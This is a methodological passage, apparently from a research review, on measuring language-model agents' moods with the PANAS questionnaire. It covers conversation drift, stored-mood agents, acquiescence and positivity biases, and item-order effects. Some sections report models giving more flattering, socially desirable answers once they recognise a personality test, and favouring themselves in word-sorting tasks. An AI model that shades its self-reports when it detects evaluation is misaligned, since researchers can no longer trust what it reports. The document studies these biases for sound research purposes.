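The number of repeated runs needed depends on the claim. With 428 stories and a standard deviation of 2.5 per reading, random variation in the ratings adds only about 0.17 points to the standard error of an average difference, even with one run. A claim about one story needs many more runs. Ten per agent would reduce the standard error of the difference at one scene from 3.5 to 1.1 points. Each run should repeat the whole loop, including writing the norm, because repeating only the questionnaire would miss any variation in the interpretation.

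#### A story in which nothing happens

Scores can also drift just because a conversation gets longer. In the ten-turn conversations that Martorell and Bianchi studied, the models' four self-ratings, including happiness, all rose on average between the first turn and the last, by 0.30 to 0.86 points on the 0-to-9 scale. *ContextEcho* (2026) asked models 25 questions at different points in long coding sessions, including "How do you feel right now?". In six models whose answers drifted, questions about experience had an average drift score of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for questions such as "What is your name?".

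A study of Marta therefore needs a control story of the same length about ordinary days at the shop. Subtracting its scores from Marta's, scene by scene, removes any drift that comes from length alone. The text that accompanies the scenes should also be similar. In Regan and colleagues' loop, the first scene has no earlier memories to draw on and the fifth has four, so even the same agent's first and last scores come from different kinds of prompt.

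With more data, a mixed-effects model can handle all of this in one analysis. It's a regression that gives each story its own starting level and, if necessary, its own rate of drift, while estimating the effects common to all stories. Martorell and Bianchi used one to separate drift over turns from the relationship they were studying.

### Asking without leaving a trace

Measuring an agent repeatedly raises the question of whether it should remember the earlier questionnaires. If it does, it will have seen 80 of its own ratings by the time the fifth event arrives. It may repeat an earlier 4 for "nervous" just to be consistent, which would look like a lasting mood. In a loop like Regan and colleagues', the next norm could also include the fact that Marta keeps filling in mood questionnaires. They describe the program storing the event and the norm, but don't mention it storing the PANAS answers.

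The cleanest way to keep the PANAS from affecting the agent's later responses is to use a temporary copy. The program copies the agent's entire current prompt, adds the PANAS to the copy, saves the ratings and deletes the copy. The original agent continues to the next event without the questionnaire in its prompt. Psychologists can't do this with people, and Martorell and Bianchi cite human studies in which reporting an emotion changed the emotional response.

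Their own experiment gives a reason to be careful with models as well. They compared a probe's reading at the start of the model's answer to a rating question with its reading at the start of the model's reply to the next ordinary message. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's previous response shifted it just as much, so the effect didn't require emotional wording. Asking the question in a discarded copy keeps it from affecting the rest of the story, but the shift still happens within the copy and may affect the ratings.

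Sometimes the questionnaire should stay in the agent's memory, for example when a researcher wants to know whether keeping a mood diary changes how the agent behaves. The diary is then part of the treatment, so the study needs a second agent without one.

It's less clear what to do when a simulated person reflects on a session and carries the result into the next one. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (2025), a model playing a client rates itself on the PANAS after each counselling session, then updates its own state. If the ratings feed into that update, a client that gives "inspired" a 5 may arrive at the next session more inspired because it filled in the form. Running some clients without the form would show whether filling it in changes what they say later.

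### Agents that store their mood as a number

In Regan and colleagues' design, a PANAS score is only a measurement. The agent has no mood stored apart from its prompts, so an insult affects it only while later prompts contain some trace of the insult. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Sentipolis* that this approach treats emotion as a "short-horizon signal". They built a simulated town of 25 agents where each agent has an emotional state that the program stores and updates.

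The state consists of three numbers from −1 to 1, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control the agent feels). A model adjusts them after every exchange in a conversation. It also makes slower adjustments when the agent reflects on what has happened to it. Between events, the numbers move back towards zero:

state after time Δt = current state × 2^(−Δt / 120 minutes).

In one example, a grocer called Tom complains to John, a pharmacist, about a man who may run for mayor. Tom dislikes the man and enjoys the conversation. Over four exchanges, his pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07 as he worries about prices. If nothing else happened, Tom's pleasure would fall to 0.36 after two hours and 0.09 after six. The program turns the numbers into emotion labels by finding the closest matches among human ratings of recorded speech. A model then writes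 a paragraph about how Tom feels, which is added to his next prompt.

Language model judges scored the agents' emotional continuity from 0 to 10. With GPT-5.2 running the agents and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging, continuity rose from 2.09 without the emotion system to 6.73 with it. GPT-4o-mini's agents also became more continuous, but all three judges rated them less believable, perhaps because a small model exaggerates the emotions described in its prompt. Human annotators agreed closely with one another about continuity on a subset of the conversations, so it seems reasonably easy to recognise.

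Some of this improvement is almost guaranteed, since an agent will probably act angry if its prompt says it's still angry. Fu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, but they explain the results inconsistently. They define each number as the full system's score minus the reduced system's, then say that negative numbers mean the full system did better. Their discussion makes sense only if they subtracted the full system's score from the reduced system's. This test also used only one model and one judge.

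A harder test is whether a stored mood adds anything for an agent that already has the full record of events. *ZifaMem* (2026) sets this standard for AI companions, because it derives the emotional state from the same dialogue history that the comparison model can read. In a separate preregistered comparison of memory systems, all of them improved the companion's responses, but *ZifaMem*'s structured memory was equivalent to the alternatives on the main outcome. A stored mood is easier to justify when the agent forgets events quickly. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a crowd simulation, agents remember only their last six notable events, which cover about 15 to 20 seconds. After that, their stored pleasantness and arousal may be the only record that something frightened them.

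#### A stored emotion that doesn't carry over

An emotion variable doesn't necessarily give an agent a continuing mood. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) simulated 537 Americans and Canadians reacting to news. They never gave their agents the PANAS. The paper turns up in searches for the questionnaire because it cites Watson and colleagues to support its assumptions about how personality relates to emotion.

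Their formula starts from a baseline based on personality, then adjusts it for the event. For anger, sadness, fear and disgust, it is

emotion = baseline − 0.25 × salience × stance,

where salience runs from 0 to 1 and stance from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). One persona strongly opposed the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, with a stance of −0.965 and a salience of 0.81, so each of these emotions rises by about 0.20. The previous emotion doesn't appear in the formula. The agents read one another's posts over ten rounds, which can affect what they write, but anger from round three has no direct influence on the emotion value in round four.

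Assigning an emotion to an agent also doesn't guarantee that the model will express it in its posts. The formula increases anger for opponents of an event, yet a classifier found less anger in posts about *Roe v. Wade* when the prompts included these emotion cues, moral values and personality than when they contained only demographic details. Average anger fell from 0.227 to 0.100, while fear and sadness rose.

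#### Using PANAS with a stored mood

A researcher could give the PANAS to an agent like Tom to check whether his stored mood affects his answers. Barrett and Russell's map provides a rough prediction. Adding pleasure and arousal gives 1.41 for Tom and 0.62 for John, so Tom should have the higher PA. Subtracting pleasure from arousal gives −0.03 for Tom and 0.76 for John, so John should have the higher NA. Dominance has no direct counterpart in either score.

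The predicted scores wouldn't prove much on their own, because Tom's prompt contains a paragraph describing him as happy and the model could repeat it. The researcher should also give the PANAS to a second discarded copy that has the conversation but not the paragraph. If Tom's PA is high only when the paragraph is there, the questionnaire is mostly measuring whether the model can read its prompt.

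## Bias toward positive answers and other answering habits

A scoring model can have the full record of what happened to Marta and still give her a misleading PANAS score because of its answering habits. Positivity bias is a tendency to read unclear situations favourably, or to rate positive words too high and negative words too low. Both this bias and acquiescence, the habit of rating everything high, can produce a high positive affect (PA) score, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

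### Two scenes that an agent read favourably

Regan and colleagues describe two stories in which their agent seemed too cheerful. In the first, the narrator sits alone in an apartment while the neighbours hold a party. EmotionBench lists the original situation under depression. The agents with and without context diverged in the third scene, when the narrator notices how quiet the apartment is compared with the noise outside. The agent with context responded positively and suggested that the narrator might be appreciating "the peacefulness they can enjoy at home".

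In the second story, the narrator prepares and gives a presentation. The original situation is a single sentence about fearing it. Both agents kept a high PA and a low NA through all five scenes. For the fourth scene, in which the room fills up and the narrator looks over the notes one last time, the interpretation describes "preparedness, composure, and professionalism".

Regan and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the ratings, tends to give positive answers when a situation is unclear. But a model can introduce positivity both when it interprets the scene and when it rates the twenty words. In both stories, the text that GPT-3.5 Turbo received with the questionnaire already contained a favourable interpretation. Even an unbiased rater would give a composed, professional speaker a low score for "nervous". The agent without context had no interpretation to rely on, but it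 also scored high on PA and low on NA in the presentation story, so the interpretation can't be the only cause.

Neither reading is obviously wrong, though. With the emotional words left out, the narrator of the presentation story checks the data, rehearses against the clock, arrives early, tests the equipment and answers the audience's questions. Nothing there suggests fear, and many readers would probably just think the narrator was well prepared. The apartment story keeps a little more of the original, since the narrator is still "solitary" at the end of the evening, but the aching heart is gone. Somebody alone at home during a neighbour's party might be lonely, annoyed by the noise or relieved not to have been invited.

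The PANAS word list makes the scores even harder to judge. A frightened speaker can be alert, attentive and determined, so a high PA is reasonable under the intended reading too, and only the low NA is suspicious. In the apartment, a high PA would be suspicious, because the list has no word for calm and somebody enjoying a peaceful evening should score fairly low. If the agent's PA rose because the interpretation was peaceful, the scoring model was treating the ten positive words as a general measure of feeling good, which would be a rating error even if the interpretation was right.

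A researcher can test the reading and rating steps separately. For the rating step, the text should state the emotion outright, as in "Marta is terrified and can't sit still", so that the model has nothing to interpret. For the reading step, the researcher can ask the model for one sentence about what the narrator probably feels and compare it with what human readers write. Giving the scoring model the same scene with a favourable and then an unfavourable interpretation would show how much the interpretation changes the scores.

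Each of Regan and colleagues' stories is a neutral version of an EmotionBench original, which allows a comparison between the two. If a model gives sensible scores for the originals and cheerful ones for the neutral versions, it can rate the PANAS words well enough. It would still be unclear whether a reader should be able to infer the emotion from the neutral version.

### A simple model of the two habits

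Let *a* be the number of points that acquiescence adds to each scale, and *d* the number of points that positivity adds to PA and takes away from NA:

observed PA = true PA + a + d

observed NA = true NA + a − d

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

a = ½ × [(observed PA − true PA) + (observed NA − true NA)]

d = ½ × [(observed PA − true PA) − (observed NA − true NA)]

Nobody knows a model's true scores, or whether it has any. For illustration only, this example uses the human averages from Huang and colleagues' study instead. Without being given a situation, people averaged 28.0 on PA and 13.6 on NA. GPT-3.5 Turbo's default scores were 11.2 points higher on PA and 12.7 points higher on NA, which gives an *a* of about 12.0 and a *d* of about −0.8. GPT-4 scored 21.8 points higher than people on PA and 3.6 points lower on NA, which gives an *a* of 9.1 and a *d* of 12.7.

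The table repeats this for all seven models. The last two columns use the scores after upsetting situations, with people's average scores after the same situations (22.9 and 24.0) as the reference.

| | a, default | d, default | a, after situations | d, after situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 16.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 | −5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.0 | −0.8 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 3.8 | −4.5 |
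| Llama 2 7B | 17.8 | −2.8 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 0.4 | 6.6 | −6.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | −3.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the model that Regan and colleagues consider positively biased, but its default scores suggest that it rates everything too high and hardly favours the positive words. Their own default scores for it are similar, with an *a* of 11.8 and a *d* of 2.5. Its high default PA therefore isn't good evidence of positivity. This doesn't refute Regan and colleagues, because a model could read unclear scenes favourably and still answer an empty prompt with high ratings for everything.

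After upsetting situations, *d* is negative for five of the seven models, meaning they leaned more negative than people did. Any positivity these models have doesn't stop them from recognising a plainly bad event. People may also have reacted too mildly to be a good standard, since they only imagined the situations, in a task Huang and colleagues expected to take two and a half minutes.

#### What the scores can't separate

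Scores at the ends of the scales distort the calculation. For example, GPT-4's *a* of 9.1 may not reflect real acquiescence. Suppose a model had no acquiescence and a *d* of 22. Its PA would be 28 + 22 = 50. Its calculated NA would be far below the minimum, so the model would rate every negative word 1 and score 10. These are almost exactly GPT-4's default scores. Giving the lowest possible rating to half the questionnaire is also hard to reconcile with acquiescence.

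Even away from those limits, the twenty ratings can't separate these habits from a mood. With x for pleasantness and y for arousal, as on Barrett and Russell's map, the model becomes

observed PA = (x + d) + (y + a)

observed NA = −(x + d) + (y + a)

Acquiescence therefore changes the scores exactly as extra arousal would, and positivity changes them as extra pleasantness would. An acquiescent model rating Marta when she is calm could give the same answers as an accurate model rating her on the exciting, nerve-racking morning when she reopens the shop.

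Psychologists often deal with acquiescence by using reverse-worded items, where agreeing lowers the score. The PANAS has none, so a high score on one scale could come from the mood, from *a* or from *d*. Looking at both scales helps narrow down the cause only if the researcher already has some idea of what the scores should be.

### How strong acquiescence is in language models

The best recent evidence comes from questionnaires that do have reversed items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 chat models a 300-item personality questionnaire. In its neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" counts towards the score and "I keep my cool" counts against it. Someone who answers by content and agrees with the first kind of item should mostly disagree with the second. Among 20,993 people, the average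 answers to the two kinds correlated at −.82. Among the models, the correlation was +.68, so models that agreed more with statements about worrying also tended to agree more with statements about staying calm.

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to this kind of response bias, depending on the trait, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. The percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's score is bias. If developers train their assistants to have similar personalities, even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences between their scores.

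The formulas in that study are a half-sum and a half-difference, much like those for *a* and *d*. They work without a human reference because both kinds of item measure the same trait. A person answering the PANAS honestly can score high on both PA and NA or low on both, so NA can't be treated as the reverse of PA to apply the same method.

Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reversed items. The larger the share, the less the models' answers to different items agreed with one another (a correlation of −.95). On scales with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96, which would normally count as good reliability. On balanced scales, the agreement fell to about zero. The PANAS wasn't one of the 29, but neither of its scales has a reversed item. A high alpha calculated across several models could therefore come entirely from some models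 giving higher numbers than others.

More capable models showed less bias, but they still showed some. On an index where the average person scored 0.09, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones 0.48. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, two of the leading models in the study, each had a substantially different profile when Meyer and colleagues used the reversed items instead of the ordinary ones.

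#### The direction varies

The bias in that study also made some models answer too high and others too low, so *a* can be negative. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that models can lean toward "no". He gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels (such as "valid" and "void") and then as yes-or-no questions about the first label. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second label.

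Braun's counts don't really support his conclusion that models prefer the word "no", whatever it means. He based it on "no" also seeming too common when he asked whether they disagreed with the label. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first label 2,915 times out of 3,394 when both were on offer, so it should have said "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed with that label. It said "no" only 1,390 times, and all five models said it less often than consistency required. They seem to have rejected the proposed label more often under both wordings, or to have struggled with the double negative. Neither pattern was clear in German or Polish, and answering a yes-or-no question about a contract is very different from rating "nervous" from 1 to 5. The results do show that a yes-or-no format can push answers in the opposite direction from human acquiescence.

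### Why models describe themselves as cheerful

Acquiescence can't explain why GPT-4 gives itself almost the best possible score on both scales. Plisiecki and colleagues propose that training shapes a model's self-reports through two processes. In the first, "persona installation", post-training gives the model a warm, absorbed and purposeful way of describing itself. In the second, "attribution gating", post-training discourages the model from claiming distress, loss of control or personal flaws, but leaves it able to attribute them to others.

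The theory was tested on 206 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Warm self-description, measured with statements such as "Even little things can make me happy", rose after post-training in 62 of 67 models. The average change was positive for all 11 organisations that had made those models.

Post-training had a less uniform effect on gating. It barely changed the average willingness to claim distress and similar experiences, but its effect seemed to depend on model size. Larger post-trained models claimed less (a correlation of −.42), while size made almost no difference among the versions without post-training (+.11). The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose score for claiming such experiences fell from .47 to .08 on a 0-to-1 scale.

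The clearest sign that models withhold these claims is the gap between their answers as themselves and as a typical person. On distress items, the most restrained quarter of models scored .19 as themselves and .47 as a typical person, so they could produce the higher answers but didn't apply them to themselves. This difference may predate post-training, since the open models without post-training already attributed slightly more distress to a simulated person than to themselves.

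Models without post-training can't follow a chat prompt, so Plisiecki and colleagues forced them to answer with a number. Some of the apparent effect of post-training could come from this change of format. The researchers also hadn't predicted the relationship with size, which they found while analysing the data.

This study did not use the PANAS, but if the theory applies to it, a chat model rating itself should score too high on PA and too low on NA, which is a positive *d*. When the model rates a character, *d* should shrink. GPT-4's default scores fit the prediction for self-ratings, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's default NA of 26.3 does not, unless its acquiescence hides the effect.

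Models also favor themselves when they sort words. One task in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) had a model assign each word in a list to either itself or a rival. When the models could correctly identify themselves, the most common response was to assign all the positive words to themselves and all the negative ones to the rival. The PANAS uses ratings and includes no rival, so a model has less reason to favor itself. Still, the sorting task is a simple way to check whether a particular model associates its own name with positive words.

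#### Answering as if somebody is judging

People often give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Language models do something similar, especially when a prompt looks like a test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items they put in each prompt. With 20 items instead of one, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a 5-point scale.

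The shift probably occurs because several items together reveal that the prompt is a test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, with only one item in the prompt, had about the same effect as showing it five items at once. Shuffling and paraphrasing the items made little difference. Reversing all of them roughly halved the shift, so acquiescence may contribute but doesn't fully explain it.

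The PANAS normally puts twenty well-known words in one prompt, which is close to the condition with the largest shift. If a model scores higher on PA and lower on NA with the full list than with one word at a time, that shift could be why. The single-word scores aren't necessarily more accurate. GPT-4's one-item averages were all between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3, which might just reflect a tendency to choose middle answers. Salecha and colleagues also tested models that are now old, and they didn't test the PANAS.

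*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. This confirms that ratings on an ordinary scale are very easy to shift, but it doesn't show how much a model flatters a character without being told to.

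### Controls and what they miss

#### Situations with a known answer

The cheapest controls are a few short texts for which the right answer is fairly clear.

| Control text | Sensible scores | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day at Marta's shop | Middling PA, NA close to 10 | A high NA suggests acquiescence |
| Marta wins a prize and is delighted | High PA, low NA | A high NA suggests acquiescence |
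| The shop burns down, and the text says that Marta is terrified and ashamed | High NA | A low NA suggests positivity in rating the words |
| The shop burns down, with no feelings mentioned | Close to human readers' ratings | A low NA suggests a favourable reading, if the previous control was fine |

Huang and colleagues used good and neutral situations to show that GPT-3.5 Turbo could tell good events from bad ones, but this contrast doesn't establish that either set of scores is at the right level. A model with an *a* of 12 could easily show the same contrast. Clear controls also don't establish how a model should read an unclear scene like the evening in the apartment, since a model may respond correctly to a fire and a prize and still assume that everyone who is alone is enjoying the quiet.

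#### Human ratings of the same text

For unclear scenes, the only reasonable standard is how people answer about the same person after reading exactly the text the model received, including any interpretation it contains.

The human averages also have standard errors, which would be about 1.5 points for PA and 0.9 for NA with 35 readers whose scores vary as much as those of EmotionBench's participants did before the situations. If those errors are independent, they alone give *a* and *d* a standard error of about 0.9 each. A *d* of −0.8 is then indistinguishable from zero, but a *d* of 12.7 is clearly above it.

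The spread of the human ratings is as useful as the average. If half the readers find the apartment peaceful and half find it lonely, the average describes almost none of them, and a model that picks one reading hasn't made a mistake. Picking the pleasant reading in scene after scene where people were divided would be a sign of positive bias. People also have answering habits, so a model that matched their ratings perfectly would copy those habits too.

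#### Several scoring models

Using several scoring models helps more with acquiescence than with positivity. Some models answer too high and others too low, so their errors in *a* may partly cancel when averaged. But post-training made nearly all the models in Plisiecki and colleagues' comparison describe themselves more warmly, so averaging self-ratings from ten chat models would probably leave most of *d* in place. The ratings could all be too positive even if they agreed closely.

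The models' disagreements are more informative. If one model gives the quiet evening a negative affect score of 12 and another gives it 28, the researcher should read both models' interpretations before averaging the scores.

#### Self-ratings and character ratings

A researcher can also present the same event to a model in different framings. One prompt could ask the model to rate its own feelings after a user insults it, another to rate Marta's feelings after a customer insults her, and a third to rate a typical person's feelings after an insult. If the model rates "upset" 1 for itself and 4 for the other two, it can link insults to being upset but leaves this out of its self-description. Such a difference matters when a prompt, like Regan and colleagues', doesn't make clear whose feelings to rate.

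A higher NA for Marta doesn't prove that her score is the accurate one, because a model might exaggerate human distress as readily as it plays down its own. The gap between framings also doesn't show that the model has a hidden mood, because the three prompts have different subjects and needn't have the same correct answers.

#### Words with opposite meanings

The researcher can add a few words that contradict items on the list, such as "calm" to go with "nervous". Plisiecki and colleagues used this pair as part of their check for acquiescence. If the correct rating for "nervous" is *t*, and "calm" is its exact opposite, the correct rating for "calm" is 6 − *t*. A model that adds *b* points to every rating then gives

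b = (nervous + calm − 6) / 2.

If Marta gets a 4 for both words, *b* is 1. Over ten words, this would add 10 points to PA and 10 to NA.

The formula assumes that everyone is somewhere between calm and nervous. Someone who is grieving might be neither and honestly answer 1 to both, which would give a *b* of −2, so it's better to compare the model's sum with human readers' sum for the same text. One pair is also weak evidence for correcting twenty words. Plisiecki and colleagues' index had only four items, and they warn that adjusting for it statistically doesn't remove acquiescence from the scores. The extra words should come in a separate prompt and stay out of PA and NA so that the totals remain comparable with the norms.

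Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, so that 1 means "extremely" and 5 means "very slightly or not at all". This method needs no new words, though nobody seems to have tested it yet. For the PANAS, the reversed half could be five positive and five negative words, with the halves swapped on a second form. If a model's unbiased rating is *t* and it adds *b* to every number, it answers *t* + *b* on the normal scale and 6 − *t* + *b* on the reversed one. The program converts the second answer back to *t* − *b*, and the average of the two is *t*.

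Reversing the number labels would cancel a preference for high numbers, but not a preference for the word "extremely" or a bias toward positive answers. It could also introduce mistakes, because a model that overlooks the reversal will report extreme fear as no fear. Using a separate prompt for each direction of the scale would make these mistakes less likely.

#### Choosing between two words

Okada and colleagues' main remedy was to replace ratings with choices between two equally desirable statements, so that neither choice would make a model look better. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts towards a good impression remained significant. The scores matched the invented people's true personalities less closely than ordinary ratings did, but for most models the correlation stayed above .50. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

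This doesn't transfer well to the PANAS, because nearly every positive word describes a more desirable state than nearly every negative one. "Excited", for example, is more desirable than "distressed". Equally desirable pairs would mostly have to come from within one scale, such as "scared" and "ashamed". Choosing between those could show what kind of distress Marta feels after the fire, but not the amount, which is what NA measures.

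#### Why subtracting a constant fails

Subtracting estimates of *a* and *d* from every later score can produce impossible values. In EmotionBench, GPT-4's default PA was 21.8 points above people's. Its PA after upsetting situations was 22.2, so subtracting 21.8 leaves 0.4, which is below the minimum possible PA of 10.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correction gives possible scores but makes them much worse:

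| | PA after situations | NA after situations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, uncorrected | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, minus its default error | 12.6 | 13.8 |

The uncorrected scores were within 3 points of people's scores, but the corrected scores were more than 10 points too low. The habits depend on whether the prompt contains a situation, how clear that situation is, and whether the model is answering about itself or somebody else. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's response bias was less consistent between questionnaires and behavioural tasks than within one questionnaire, so an estimate of *a* from a personality test may not apply to the PANAS.

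A correction is more likely to work if the researcher fits it to the same kind of text that the study uses. People and the model could both rate, say, 100 scenes. The researcher would fit a regression on half of them to predict the human PA and NA from the model's scores, then test the predictions on the other half. The regression would have to be refitted for each scoring model and prompt. It also can't recover differences that are missing from the ratings. If the model answers 1 to every negative word on both a quiet day and a slightly worrying one, both days get the same corrected NA. Only a finer measurement, such as the probability-weighted average of the digits, could distinguish them.

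## Randomising the order of the items

An order effect is a change in a word's rating caused by its place in the list or by the words before it. Researchers usually deal with order effects by shuffling the words. Regan and colleagues reshuffled them for every form, while Huang and colleagues, in EmotionBench, averaged ten differently ordered runs of each situation. Both practices are easy and sensible, provided the program records which rating belongs to which word. But shuffling corrects only some order effects and does not reduce positivity bias.

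### How order changes a rating

An item's position in the list may affect its rating. For example, a model might give slightly lower ratings towards the end of a long list, whichever words are there.

Earlier ratings can also influence later ones, since they are in the model's context as it writes. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave models a 120-item personality questionnaire as one long conversation and replaced every earlier answer with the middle option. The models normally chose that option only two or three times. With the altered answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Real answers are rarely so uniform, but if the shuffle puts six negative words in a row, a calm agent rates each of them 1 and might then give "attentive" a 1 as well.

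Similar words placed next to each other are a related problem. If "scared", "afraid" and "nervous" come one after another, the model might pick one number for all three. It's more likely to rate each one separately if they are far apart.

### What shuffling averages out

A simple model of a rating is

rating = item level + general bias + position effect + noise.

The item level is the rating the word should get. The general bias covers the model's answering habits, such as rating everything high or favouring positive words. The position effect depends only on the word's place in the list.

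If every word appears equally often in every place, the noise averages out over many forms and leaves

average rating = item level + general bias + average position effect.

The position effect is still there, but it's now the same for every word. The general bias hasn't changed at all, because it belongs to the word and not to its place. With *a* for acquiescence and *d* for positivity, as before, and *c* for ten times the average position effect, the totals are

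PA = true PA + a + d + c

NA = true NA + a − d + c.

Even perfect shuffling therefore leaves all of *d* in the scores. The remaining position effect, *c*, also looks exactly like acquiescence because it moves both totals by the same amount. Consistent with this, Salecha and colleagues found that shuffling the items made little difference to how desirable GPT-4's answers were.

#### A worked example

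Suppose ratings fall by 0.02 with each place in the list, so the last word gets 0.38 less than it would have got in first place. (Single ratings are usually whole numbers, so this is an average over many forms.)

If all the positive words come first, PA falls by 0.9 points and NA by 2.9, so the difference PA − NA is 2.0 points too high. If positive and negative words strictly alternate, starting with a positive one, PA falls by 1.8 points and NA by 2.0, so the difference is only 0.2 points too high.

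For a random order, let S be the sum of the ten places that the positive words occupy. All twenty places add up to 210, so the error in PA − NA is

−0.02 × [S − (210 − S)] = −0.04 × (S − 105).

In a random order, S has a mean of 105 and a variance of 10 × 10 × 21 / 12 = 175, so its standard deviation is 13.2. The error therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.04 × 13.2, or about 0.53 points. Averaging over ten independent random orders reduces the standard deviation to 0.53 / √10, or about 0.17.

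With the original PANAS order, a steady drift like this one causes an error of only −0.04 points in PA − NA, because the positions of the positive words add up to 106. A researcher who keeps that order therefore gets a more accurate PA − NA than one who uses a single random order. The drift would still distort comparisons between words, because "interested" always comes first and "afraid" always comes last.

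#### When the lowest answer gets in the way

The example assumes that every rating can fall. If a calm agent already gives 1 to every negative word, NA stays at 10 wherever those words appear in the list. The ratings of the positive words still fall by 0.19 on average, so PA falls by 1.9 points. PA − NA is then 1.9 points too low, and shuffling the items will not correct this.

This also makes it harder to compare situations. After the fire, Marta's negative ratings are well above 1 and can fall with position, but on an ordinary day they are already at 1 and can't. The same drift would make the rise in her NA look smaller than it is.

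### Why carry-over does not average out

Shuffling works less well against carry-over. Suppose a cheerful agent's true rating is 4 for every positive word and 1 for every negative word, so its true PA − NA is 30, but each rating it gives moves a tenth of the way towards the previous word's true rating. A positive word that follows a negative one then gets 3.7, and a negative word that follows a positive one gets 1.3.

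In a random order, a word follows one of the opposite kind half the time, on average. PA is then 38.5 and NA is 11.5, a difference of 27. More random orders would only make this estimate more precise. The table compares the difference with the effect of the drift in the earlier example.

| Order of the words | Error in PA − NA from the drift | PA − NA with carry-over (should be 30) |
|---|---|---|
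| All positive words first | +2.0 | 29.7 |
| Strict alternation, positive first | +0.2 | 24.3 |
| Original PANAS order | −0.04 | 25.5 |
| Average over random orders | 0 | 27.0 |

Alternating positive and negative words is nearly the best order if ratings drift steadily, but the worst if one rating carries over to the next. Putting all the positive words first has the opposite result. That isn't a good reason to group the words, because a model that sees ten positive words together may rate them as a block. No single order is best in general, so a researcher needs to know which effect a model shows.

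Carry-over also makes measured changes too small. If it pulls PA − NA a tenth of the way towards zero both before and after an event, the measured change is a tenth smaller than the true change.

### How large order effects are

No study seems to have isolated the effect of item order in the PANAS itself. Regan et al. and the EmotionBench team shuffled the items on every form, but neither reports comparing the results with repeated runs in a fixed order. The spread of their scores therefore includes both order effects and any other variation between runs.

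Answers can vary even at temperature 0 with the items in the same order. In CAPE, Sandhan and colleagues gave models the same questions in the same order three times. When they asked each question separately, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer all three times for 87% of the items, and GPT-4 Turbo for 84%. So some of the variation in GPT-3.5 Turbo's default NA in EmotionBench (a standard deviation of 2.0) probably has nothing to do with order. GPT-4's default NA didn't vary at all, but this is weak evidence that order doesn't affect it, because GPT-4 gave every negative word a 1, the lowest possible rating.

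The best evidence on size comes from personality questionnaires and surveys, and it's mixed.

#### Personality questionnaires

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) concluded that item order doesn't affect GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a 44-item personality questionnaire, after finding no significant differences between the original order, one fixed shuffle and 100 random orders. Huang also led EmotionBench.

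Their printed results don't support that conclusion very well. Average extraversion fell from 4.11 in the original order to 3.94 in the random ones, and average neuroticism rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Both differences are 0.17 with similar standard deviations, yet the reported p-values are 0.05 and 0.36. If each average comes from 100 runs, as the description suggests, an ordinary t-test gives p-values of about 0.005 and 0.004. A shift of 0.17 per item is small, but over ten PANAS words it would add up to 1.7 points.

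The CAPE study compared three orders: random, grouped by trait, and a rotation that took one item from each of the five traits in turn. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had stable personality profiles across all three, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B were sensitive to order, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Gemini and Llama were also the two models that switched completely to the middle option after the tampering, which suggests that carry-over causes much of their sensitivity, although four models are too few to be sure. Sandhan and colleagues show the profiles only in a chart, so the exact size of the shifts is unclear.

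In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) found more widespread sensitivity to item order. They gave open models two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders at temperature 0. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual five-point items.

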